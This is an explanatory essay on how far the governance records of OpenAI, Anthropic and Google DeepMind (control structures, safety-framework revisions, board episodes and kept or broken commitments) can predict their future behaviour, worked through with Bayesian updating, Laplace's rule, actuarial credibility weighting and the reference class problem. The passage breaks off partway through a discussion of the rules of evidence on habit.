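# What an AI lab's governance record can and cannot show about its future behaviour

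## What a governance record is and what it is asked to show

A company's governance record is the documented history of who controlled it, what it committed to, and what it did when events tested its commitments or controls. People who must decide how far to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) company often treat that history as evidence of how the company will behave. A legislator does this when accepting a voluntary promise instead of passing a law, and an engineer does it when choosing an employer. People judge banks and airlines in much the same way, but they have to rely more on the past when judging AI companies because outsiders see so little of what those companies are doing now. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law, says in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that companies can publish so little that it is hard to tell good governance from bad.

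Most of the argument concerns OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day).

### Who controls the three companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in control. It held only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, but special voting rights let it appoint every director of the company and replace any of them at any time. Nearly all the Foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee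 can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. But Stokel-Walker reports that the decision to release a model usually falls to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place. OpenAI remains privately held and has ruled out listing its shares in 2026, The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

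Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, broke away from OpenAI and is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, but two small groups share control of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's rules aim to keep the Trust's five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three directors. If most of the founders cannot agree how to cast it, the share follows the public's votes. Otherwise, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to Anthropic's filing. It is less clear who decides whether to release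 a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board.

Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which belongs to the listed company Alphabet. Shareholders control Alphabet through ordinary votes, but Alphabet (2026) lists one class of share with ten votes, one with a single vote and one with none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 52% of the voting power, according to a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's full board takes responsibility for AI risk. In 2026 it urged shareholders to reject a proposal on board oversight of AI, arguing that existing arrangements were enough. An internal Launch Review forum reviews individual models and approves their release, according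 to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026).

### What belongs in the record

The control structures just described are the first part of a governance record. Changes to them are another, because a description of who holds power today doesn't show how that power has shifted. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a body that would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trust now elects four of seven. The founders gained their controlling share only with the 2026 listing. The record has to include both changes, because the trust alone would suggest steady growth in independent oversight, while the share alone would suggest that the founders were entrenching themselves.

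A governance record also includes commitments, which are public statements that the company will act in a given way, whether or not anyone can enforce them. OpenAI's memorandum with California contains commitments that a public official negotiated and can follow up on. Most of the labs' promises about dangerous models are less binding. They appear in safety frameworks, which are the labs' published rules for testing their most capable models and for what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold.

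Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a typical example. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close the model comes to each level. If the model has reached a level that concerns misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it. Google makes this judgement itself, and may consider whether rivals' public models are similarly capable and less protected. Other companies' frameworks are broadly similar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR that predates the 2026 revisions, covers twelve developers, including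 Meta, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

Frameworks change often. Anthropic lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including a complete rewrite in February 2026 that dropped an earlier promise to pause. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions since May 2024, and Google tells readers to expect the current one to "evolve substantially". A record with only the latest text is therefore of little use for judging whether a company kept its commitments. It needs to include the old versions with their dates and show whether a company broke a rule or changed it first.

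A record also covers what happened when someone used a control or when a commitment began to conflict with the lab's other interests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back in his job, and most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Someone who had read only the formal rules would have known that the board could dismiss its chief executive, but would have misjudged how effective that power was.

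The last part is disclosure, which covers what the company reveals about itself and when. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and published its shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new version of the policy extended the testing interval to six months. A sceptic will notice that the company assessed its own lapses and then loosened the rule it had missed. But outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay any other way.

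### Wrongdoing, trust and prediction

Arguments about a lab's past tend to mix three separate questions: whether the lab did wrong, whether it deserves trust, and what it will do.

Altman's dismissal and return show that people can disagree about blame and still draw the same lesson for the future. People still dispute who was at fault, even though an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety. But those who side with the old board and those who side with Altman can agree that a board may be unable to uphold a dismissal when staff and investors oppose it.

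Whether to trust a lab depends on both how it is likely to behave and what the person relying on it stands to lose. Suppose a firm that wants a chatbot to draft customer letters and an official responsible for preventing biological attacks agree that there is a 90% chance a lab will finish its safety tests before its next release. That may be enough for the firm, while the official may find a 10% chance of failure intolerable. More evidence about the lab's past may not resolve their disagreement about whether to trust it.

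Only the question of what the company will do requires a forecast, and a usable forecast needs a specific act, a date and stated conditions. The question "Is this lab trustworthy?" includes none of these, so no event could settle it.

OpenAI's restructuring is a case where a question of trust is easy to convert into one that can be checked. The company committed to having a second Foundation director, within a year, who would serve only on the Foundation's board and have no vote on the company's. In November 2025, someone who doubted this could have asked whether at least two Foundation directors would have no vote on the company's board by 28 October 2026. The answer was yes, because Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 as a non-voting observer on the company's board, a status Zico Kolter already had. But the answer depended on the question's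 wording. OpenAI had written that a director would "transition" to the new role, which suggests someone already on the board, and Christiano was a newcomer, so the answer would have been no if the question had specified a sitting director.

The answer did not settle the argument over trust. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, says OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards. That is a reasonable complaint about the arrangement, but it does not make the forecast any less correct.

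Harder questions need conditions. A forecaster might ask whether OpenAI, if its Safety and Security Committee orders it to hold back a model before the end of 2027, will withhold the model until the committee lifts the order. Without that condition, two years in which the committee never issued an order would look like two years of obedience. Anthropic now promises reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models, so a forecaster might also ask whether it will publish such a report within thirty days of releasing its next most capable model. The forecaster must decide beforehand whether amending the promise in the meantime would count as a failure or cancel the question.

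Outsiders also have to be able to see the act. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Critics of the restructuring had already set out five indicators in Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, to be followed over the coming year as signs of whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously.

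### What a forecaster can consult

A forecaster can use the company's record, its stated commitments and its incentives. For the question about an order to hold back a model, the record includes November 2023, when people inside OpenAI tried and failed to overrule its chief executive. The commitments include the memorandum that gives the committee its power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports another commitment, announced by Delaware's attorney general, that on safety and security issues the company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

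Incentives concern who stands to gain or lose from a decision. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, so the charity, which can stop a release, would lose money if doing so hurt the share price. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic's trustees have no such stake. Its founders do own about 240 million shares each, but they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Incentives also affect how outsiders judge a promise. When four leading American labs endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, critics quickly pointed out what the labs might gain from one, as Olson reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026).

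### How far evidence should move a belief

Suppose a forecaster is judging whether a company has a disposition, or stable tendency, to keep its safety commitments when doing so is expensive. The forecaster knows nothing particular about the company and gives the claim a probability of 50%. This is the prior, the probability of a claim before considering the evidence in question. The company then postpones a lucrative release by two months to finish tests it had promised.

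Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the change. It calls for two estimates: how probable the delay would be if the company had the disposition, and how probable it would be if the company lacked it. Say 60% and 20%; the numbers are invented. Dividing 60 by 20 gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 3. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it:

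odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A prior of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Counting companies gives the same result. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half have the disposition and half don't. Sixty of the companies with the disposition delay their release, and so do twenty of those without it. Of the eighty companies that delayed, sixty have the disposition, which is 75%.

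The prior matters as much as the evidence. A forecaster who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 3 to 9, or 25%. The two forecasters give the delay the same weight but still reach very different probabilities. If a delay raises a forecaster's estimate, a release on schedule must lower it. Had the company released on schedule, the ratio would have been 40 to 80, or one half, and the forecaster who started at 50% should have dropped to 33%. Someone who would treat a delay as proof of good character but a punctual release as uninformative is not weighing the evidence.

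Good and bad companies would do many of the same things. Such conduct has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it shows almost nothing about which kind of company one is dealing with. Suppose 95% of careful frontier developers would publish a safety framework and 90% of careless ones would too. The ratio is then about 1.06, and a forecaster at 50% should move to roughly 51%. Figures like these are plausible, since METR's comparison already includes twelve developers, and the law has since pushed the ratio even closer to 1. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's latest version, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have issued separate frameworks meant to satisfy Californian and European rules. A framework's contents can be more informative than its existence. The same review faults Google's for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal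 teams disagree.

Careful and careless organisations both miss deadlines by three days, so Anthropic's late tests are very weak evidence against it. Its decision to publish the lapse is somewhat better evidence in its favour, because a careless company would be more likely to keep quiet. But admitting a trivial fault does a company little harm, so this evidence is still weak. OpenAI had signed an agreement with a state attorney general and had a year to fill one board seat, so almost any company in its position would have appointed a second Foundation-only director. A forecaster who gave the appointment a 95% chance in November 2025 was right, but learned almost nothing from it about what OpenAI would do if its safety committee tried to stop a release.

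## How far a record of kept and broken promises should move a forecast

Most records cover several promises, and companies keep their promises at many different rates, so sorting them into two kinds is too crude. But using the raw rate of kept promises as the forecast gives extreme results when a record is short. If a lab has had four opportunities, meaning occasions on which it could have kept or broken a commitment, and has kept its word once, the raw rate gives a 25% chance that it will keep its next promise. The same method would give a 0% chance to a company that had broken its only promise so far, and 100% to one that had kept its only promise.

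### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a less jumpy answer in the 1770s. If a company has kept s promises in n opportunities, then

chance of keeping the next promise = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a lab will keep its next promise by adding two imaginary promises to its record, one kept and one broken. For a lab that kept one of four promises, the estimate is 2/6, or 33%. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) rewrites the rule as a weighted average of a starting guess of 50% and the observed rate. The guess gets a weight of 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of promises in the record. That weight is a third after four promises and shrinks as the record grows.

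The rule follows from three assumptions: the company has a fixed but unknown chance of keeping any promise, the outcomes are otherwise independent, and every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the first opportunity. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces two centuries of argument about these assumptions. Much of the ridicule of the rule concerned Laplace's own example, in which he took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next morning. Laplace meant the rule for someone who knows only the count, and as Zabell points out, he immediately added that the odds would be incomparably greater for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise.

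Before looking at an AI company's record, a forecaster usually has some idea of what the company would give up by keeping a promise, who can enforce it and how similar firms have behaved. Starting every forecast at 50% ignores that information. It also assumes that a promise to stop training a valuable model is as likely to be kept as a promise to publish a short report.

The rule of succession also assumes a fixed rate. Zabell credits the English logician W. E. Johnson with a more exact version of this assumption, which statisticians now call exchangeability. It requires the forecaster to think any order of the same outcomes equally likely. Someone who expects a company to improve with practice doesn't think this, so they shouldn't use the rule without changing it. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*,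 note that the model does not allow for a change from one trial to the next.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Karl Popper, researchers look for swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina, and find only white ones. This doesn't help them tell whether all swans are white or whether swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. Both theories predict white swans in Raleigh, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A lab's record can have the same problem. If a company kept its promises while it was well ahead of its rivals, those promises, however many there are, can't show whether it keeps its promises in general or only when it is ahead.

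### Starting from similar companies

A forecaster can replace the 50% start with something better informed. This requires a reference class, which is the set of similar cases from which the forecaster takes a starting frequency. The frequency itself is the base rate. The formula becomes

chance of keeping the next promise = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

Here a and b are the numbers of imaginary earlier occasions on which a typical member of the class kept and broke a promise, respectively. Laplace's rule is the special case where a and b both equal 1.

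Suppose companies like this one keep 60% of such promises, and the forecaster gives that base rate the same weight as ten observed opportunities, so that a is 6 and b is 4. For the lab that kept one promise in four, the estimate is then (6 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 50%, compared with 33% under Laplace's rule and 25% from the raw rate. The 60% base rate and its weight are invented for this example, and a real forecast would need measured rates.

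When a company has broken three promises out of four, lowering the forecast only from 60% to 50% can be reasonable, because luck alone could fairly easily produce that record. A company that really keeps 60% of its promises will keep one or none of any four about 18% of the time.

Starting from the records of similar companies also makes the forecast less sensitive to mistakes in the count. Whether Anthropic broke a promise by finishing its tests three days late is a matter of definition, and most records contain a few such cases. If one of the three breaches here were that minor and the forecaster counted it as a kept promise, the forecast would rise from 50% to 57%, compared with a rise from 33% to 50% under Laplace's rule.

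### How much the company's own record should count

The forecast is again a weighted average, this time of the base rate and the company's own rate. The company's own rate gets a weight of

n / (n + a + b)

In the example this is 4/14, or 29%. The record would need ten opportunities to count for as much as the class does.

The forecaster still has to justify the ten. Actuaries deal with this problem whenever they decide how far a customer's own claims should move its premium away from the average for its class. They call the weight on the customer's history its credibility. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, gives it as n/(n + K), where

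K = average variance within a company / variance between companies

Variance measures how widely numbers scatter. The variance within a company is the part due to luck, since even a company with a steady rate keeps some promises and breaks others. The variance between companies measures how far apart their true rates are. For promises that a company either keeps or breaks, K equals a + b. A forecaster who picks ten with a base rate of 60% is therefore assuming that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which puts roughly two-thirds of companies between 45% and 75%.

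Other beliefs about the spread lead to very different forecasts from the same record:

| Standard deviation of companies' true rates | a + b | Weight on this company's record | Forecast after 1 kept promise in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 4% | 59% |
| 15 points | 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 35 points | 1 | 80% | 32% |

If companies all keep their promises at nearly the same rate, three breaches are probably bad luck and should hardly change the forecast. If those rates have a spread of 35 points, many companies keep almost every promise and many others keep very few, so a handful of outcomes is strong evidence of which kind this company is.

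A wrong K can badly distort a forecast. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) uses the results of 96 American commercial vehicle insurers. The standard method, which estimates one K for all insurers, gave a typical small insurer's own history 16% of the weight. When Morris estimated K from the small insurers alone, the weight rose to 85%. In the two years that Morris held back as a test, the standard method's forecasts for small insurers were much too close to the average. A thin record can therefore deserve a lot of weight if the companies really differ from one another.

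Morris had ten years of results for every insurer, but there are only three leading AI labs and a few years of safety frameworks, so nobody can estimate the variance between labs with any confidence. *Loss Data Analytics* mentions that actuaries sometimes choose K by judgement. Forecasters of AI companies have little alternative, but they can state the value they chose. Two people who disagree about whether three breaches matter may have different views about how much AI companies vary, and it would be more useful for them to discuss that.

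If a lab has had no opportunities to keep or break a promise, as when its safety committee has never issued an order, n is zero and the record gets no weight. The forecast should then stay at the base rate, however many years pass.

### Clean records

If a company has had opportunities to break its promises and never has, its raw breach rate of zero is plainly too optimistic, but we can still put an upper bound on the true rate. If the company has a probability p of breaking each promise, its chance of getting through n independent opportunities without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, because a clean record would be surprising at any higher rate.

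For more than about 30 opportunities, the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

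The shortcut works fairly well even for 20 cases, where it gives 15% and the exact figure is 14%. So a lab with 20 opportunities and no breaches could still break one promise in seven. With four opportunities and no breaches, the breach rate could be as high as 53%. A lab needs 59 opportunities without a breach to bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. An AI lab is unlikely to face that many serious tests of a single kind of promise.

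People often use the ceiling as a forecast, but it is only an upper limit on the breach rate. After 20 opportunities without a breach, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a breach at the next one at 1/22, or 4.5%. A forecaster who starts from a reference class that keeps 60% of its promises, and gives that rate the weight of ten observations, should put the chance at 13%. If the class keeps 95%, the same weighting gives a chance under 2%.

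Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found that even supposedly neutral starting assumptions (priors) give very different results when there are no bad events to count. With no bad events in 20 cases, the 95% ceiling on the risk ranged from almost zero to 13%, depending on the prior. They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. In their example, 167 patients receive a new dye for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The 3/n shortcut gives a ceiling of 1.8%, but the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting from the old dye's rate, they estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022%.

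Their paper also shows how using the ceiling to be cautious can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the ceiling as the test's false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the best estimate gave 5.3%, so the cautious figure made the illness look less likely than it was. Someone who uses the ceiling for an auditor that has never raised a false alarm will make the same mistake and be too slow to believe the auditor's first accusation against a lab.

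A perfect record is weaker evidence that a company will never break a promise than that it will keep the next one. Under Laplace's rule, a company that has kept 20 promises out of 20 has a 95% chance of keeping the next one but only a 51% chance of keeping the next 20. The more promises it makes, the closer its chance of keeping them all gets to zero. Zabell traces this to the prior, which spreads probability so thinly over all possible rates of promise-keeping that a rate of exactly 100% gets none. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch pointed out in 1919 that giving that rate some probability from the start solves the problem.

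Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will never break a certain kind of promise, perhaps because a court would enforce it, and spreads the other 80% evenly over all possible breach rates. After 20 opportunities without a breach, the forecaster should put the chance that the company will never break such a promise at 84%, and the chance of a breach at the next opportunity at only 0.7%. If the company then breaks a promise at that next opportunity, the forecaster has to abandon the idea that it never will, and the chance of another breach the following time rises to 8.7%, twelve times the earlier figure. People who react strongly to the first broken promise after a long run of kept ones may therefore be reasoning well, as long as they had some reason to think the promise unbreakable.

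### Linked events and old events

All of these formulas treat the events as separate pieces of evidence. But the lab's four opportunities to keep a promise could all have arisen from one rushed launch, in which it skipped an outside test, cut short an internal review and published its risk report late, though it notified the regulator as promised. Counting these as four separate events would then overstate the evidence.

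The usual correction converts linked events into a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between any two of the events, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out the same way. Luck cancels out less when events are linked, so their average is noisier. The formula gives the number of independent events whose average would be equally noisy. Four events with a correlation of 0.5 count as 4/2.5, or 1.6, independent events. The lab's record shrinks in proportion, from one kept promise in four to 0.4 in 1.6, and the forecast becomes 6.4/11.6, or 55%, instead of 50%.

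Adding more linked events adds little evidence. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred of them count for less than two independent ones, so a long list of complaints about one decision is still close to a single piece of evidence. Similarly, if 20 clean opportunities have a correlation of just 0.1, they count as about seven independent ones, and the ceiling on the breach rate rises from 14% to roughly 35%.

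The correlation between the events should reflect only what they share beyond involving the same company, because the company's own rate already accounts for the company's influence. Four events are too few to measure this correlation, so a forecaster has to judge it from how the events came about, for instance by asking whether one executive's decision or one deadline led to all of them.

Old events should also count for less because the company may have changed. Morris warns that when a risk drifts, old experience can be "actively harmful" because it pulls the estimate towards a level that may no longer exist. One simple remedy is to reduce each event's weight as it ages. If the weight halves every year, four opportunities a year apart count as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, or 1.875 in total. The forecast is then 59% if the one kept promise is the most recent and 52% if it is the oldest. Without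 the discount, it is 50% in either case.

Both discounted forecasts are closer to the 60% base rate because discounting the company's record gives the reference class more weight. If a company asks people to disregard its old breaches, it should expect them to disregard the promises it kept in those years too.

How quickly to discount older evidence is partly an empirical question. Morris estimated the rate from the insurers' results and found that it differed widely by insurer size. Each year counted for 84% as much as the following year among medium-sized insurers, 60% among small ones and only 13% among large ones. Using these estimated rates with more flexible credibility weights reduced forecast error by 25% compared with the standard method, with an uncertainty range of 7% to 42%. If the right discount varies this much within one kind of insurance, there's little reason to expect a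 single correct figure for corporate promises.

Gradual fading is also the wrong model for a sudden change. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied how to price insurance for Waymo's driverless cars, whose risk may change suddenly with each software release. Jang estimates a separate adjustment for each version but lets the versions inform one another, so a new release inherits only part of its predecessor's record. A forecaster could treat a lab's record the same way after a change of board.

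### Which companies count as similar

The base rate of 60% depended on which companies were counted as "like this one", and there is no single right way to choose them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek explains that one event can be classified in several ways and have a different probability under each.

OpenAI is an AI lab. It is also a technology firm, a charity that turned commercial and a firm in a race with its rivals. All four descriptions are true. The base rates below are invented, and each has a weight of ten opportunities:

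| Reference class | Base rate for keeping promises | Forecast after 1 kept promise in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | 70% | 57% |
| AI labs | 60% | 50% |
| Charities that turned commercial | 50% | 43% |
| Firms in a race | 40% | 36% |

A defender of the company can choose the top row and a critic can choose the bottom row without either making an arithmetic error.

A forecaster needs to classify the promise as well as the company. One who had classed OpenAI's commitment to appoint another Foundation-only director as just another voluntary promise by an AI lab would have started with a probability well below 95% that OpenAI would keep it.

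Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues that versions of it also arise in the main rival views, including the view that probabilities are personal beliefs. A forecaster who is just reporting a 50% degree of belief still needs a reason for not believing 36%. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should constrain a belief about a single case.

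The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible when data are plentiful, but narrow classes of AI companies have very few members. The class of charities that turned into commercial AI labs and are now racing their rivals may contain only OpenAI, in which case its base rate is OpenAI's own record. Even when using the wider class of AI labs, a forecaster has to exclude the company being assessed from the base rate, or its breaches will count twice.

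The choice of class matters less when the record is longer. If the company had kept 10 promises out of 40 instead of one out of four, the four classes would give forecasts between 28% and 34%. Zabell describes a general result by Bruno de Finetti that, given enough exchangeable events, people with very different starting points will end up expecting roughly the frequency they have observed. This result is of little help to someone judging a lab on four events.

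A forecaster can also use data to choose the reference class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of customers can try several classifications and keep the one that predicts claims best. A forecaster who wants to know whether one lab will keep one promise gets only one result, usually too late to be useful.

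The remaining option is to average over the classes. The plain average of the four forecasts in the table is 46%. A more careful average gives more weight to the classes in which the record is more probable. One kept promise in four is about three times as probable for a company in the racing class as for one in the technology class. If all four classes start with equal weight, the record raises the racing class from 25% to 38% and lowers the technology class to 12%, which reduces the forecast to 43%.

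Similarity can guide the starting weights. In Jang's model, evidence from one city counts for more in another if the two have similar roads, junctions and pedestrian traffic. Distance on a map is a poor guide, since central Phoenix has more in common with central Austin than with its own suburbs. Grouping companies as "AI labs" may be a poor guide too. Google DeepMind belongs to a large listed company, so for a promise that depends on shareholders' patience, other technology firms may be a better guide to its conduct than OpenAI is. But Jang had data on 116 million miles of driving in four cities, and calculated that it would take about twelve cities to show that the learned measure of similarity improved the forecasts, so three labs are too few to show which measure is best.

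Whatever weights a forecaster gives the four classes, the average lies between 36% and 57%. Averaging does replace an argument about classes with one about weights, and anyone can change the answer by adding a fifth class. But a regulator who would insist on outside inspections at either figure can stop arguing about the reference class, while one who would insist at 36% but not at 57% needs to defend the choice.

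## Telling a single episode from a pattern

If a lab has broken three of its four promises, critics will probably call that a pattern, which implies that the lab is likely to break more. An episode is one event, or several events that result from one decision, and it may never recur. A pattern is similar conduct repeated over separate opportunities, often enough to suggest a common cause that is still present.

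Anyone who alleges a pattern therefore has to show that the acts resemble each other and that the company faced a separate choice each time. They also have to count all the occasions on which the company could have done the same thing, including those on which it didn't. Finally, they have to show that whatever led to the breaches is still present. If a lab published three reports late because one person wrote them all, and it has since hired a team, the three delays are weak evidence that the fourth will be late.

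### Three breaches out of how many?

People often leave out how many chances a company had to break a promise, and that number can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a forecaster knows that a company breaks either 10% or 50% of its promises, but has no idea which. If the company has broken three promises, which rate is more likely depends on how many it made.

The 50% company is five times as likely as the 10% company to break any given promise, so each breach multiplies the odds in favour of the 50% company by 5, and three breaches multiply them by 125. The 10% company is 1.8 times as likely to keep a promise (90% against 50%), so each kept promise divides the odds by 1.8. If the company broke three promises in five opportunities, it kept two, and the odds are 125/3.24, or about 39 to 1, that it is the 50% company. If it broke three in 30 opportunities, it kept 27, and the odds are more than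 60,000 to 1 that it is the 10% company.

| Opportunities | Broken | Odds from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 39 to 1 for the 50% company |
| 10 | 3 | 2 to 1 for the 50% company |
| 12 | 3 | 1.6 to 1 for the 10% company |
| 20 | 3 | 175 to 1 for the 10% company |
| 30 | 3 | 62,000 to 1 for the 10% company |

The evidence switches from favouring one explanation to favouring the other between 11 and 12 opportunities. The last figure is enormous in large part because the calculation compares only two explanations and treats every promise as independent, so it does not justify near-certainty about a real lab. The calculation is more reliable for judging which explanation the evidence favours than how strongly it does so.

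Often nobody knows how many opportunities a company had to break its word. If the forecaster thinks 5 and 30 opportunities equally likely, three breaches favour the company that breaks its word 50% of the time by only about 1.3 to 1. A reader who learns that a company "has broken its word three times", but not how many promises it made, should hardly change their estimate of how reliable it is.

The breach rate also depends on which promises are counted. Suppose 27 of the 30 promises were to publish a report and the company kept them all, while the other three were to hold back a model until its tests were complete and the company broke every one. Its overall breach rate is 10%, but its rate on the promises that protect people is 100%, though from only three opportunities. A defender can nearly always lower the rate by adding easy promises, and a critic can raise it by excluding most of the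 promises the company kept. The choice of what to count should depend on what is being forecast. If the question is whether the company will hold back a model, the promises to publish reports should be counted separately.

### Who chose the examples

The odds of 39 to 1 were calculated on the assumption that someone had looked at all five opportunities and reported what happened at each. But most lists of a company's misdeeds come from a critic who searches the record for breaches and stops after finding enough for an article.

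Suppose the critic can check 30 promises and will publish if at least three were broken. A company that breaks half its promises will almost certainly have broken at least three of the 30, but a company that breaks 10% has a 59% chance of having done so too. The published list therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 (100 divided by 59). With 100 promises to check, the ratio is almost exactly 1, because either company will almost certainly have broken at least three.

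A company's own list of kept promises has the same weakness. A company that is as likely to break each promise as to keep it still has a 98% chance of keeping at least ten out of 30, which is enough to fill such a list.

A list of cases is less likely to be selective if the compiler sets the rule for inclusion before looking at the outcomes, for example "every frontier model the company released in these two years", and then records every case that fits. When that is impossible, it helps to know how hard the compiler searched. Three examples of bad conduct from an opponent who could search years of internal email may even count in the company's favour, if a worse company would have left many more to find.

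Double counting also inflates a list of failures, whether a critic counts each failure from one rushed launch separately or counts every report of the same failure. When three people describe one broken promise, a forecaster should be more confident that the company broke it but should still count it only once.

### How courts draw the line

Judges have argued for more than a century about when someone's past may be used as evidence against them. Some of their rules are based on how strong the evidence is. Others protect people from unfair treatment or encourage conduct that society wants, and a forecaster has less reason to follow those.

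Under Rule 401 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023), evidence is relevant in American federal courts if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Evidence with any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets this test. Rule 404 excludes much of this relevant evidence by barring parties from using a person's character, or earlier wrongs that reveal it, to prove that the person acted in character on a particular occasion.

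The committee that drafted Rule 404 conceded that the rule's basis "lies more in history and experience than in logic". To explain why it kept the rule for civil cases, it quoted a Californian law commission, which gave two reasons. The first was that character evidence has only slight probative value. Forecasters should take this seriously, because a general trait such as honesty is a weak guide to a single act. The second, a concern about fairness, was that jurors would reward the good man and punish the bad one whatever the evidence showed about the case. An official deciding whether to rely on a lab's promise isn't punishing anyone and can consider the lab's whole past, although dislike of a company can distort an official's judgement as easily as a juror's.

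Rule 404 also has exceptions that are useful to a forecaster. Courts may admit earlier acts to prove motive, plan, knowledge or "absence of mistake". The lawyer has to explain how the earlier act is connected to the new one, rather than argue that a person of bad character probably acted badly again.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents an injured person from using a company's safety improvements after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it. This is a policy choice, meant to avoid discouraging repairs. A forecaster doesn't need to protect that incentive, and should treat a repair as evidence about how the company will behave from now on.

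#### Routine practice

Courts admit evidence of habit much more readily than evidence of character. Rule 406 allows a court to hear evidence of "a person's habit or an organization's routine practice" as proof that they acted the same way on the occasion in dispute. The drafters' notes, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), describe a habit as a regular response to a repeated, specific situation, such as always taking a certain staircase two steps at a time. Signalling before every left turn is a habit in this sense, rather than a character trait like carefulness.

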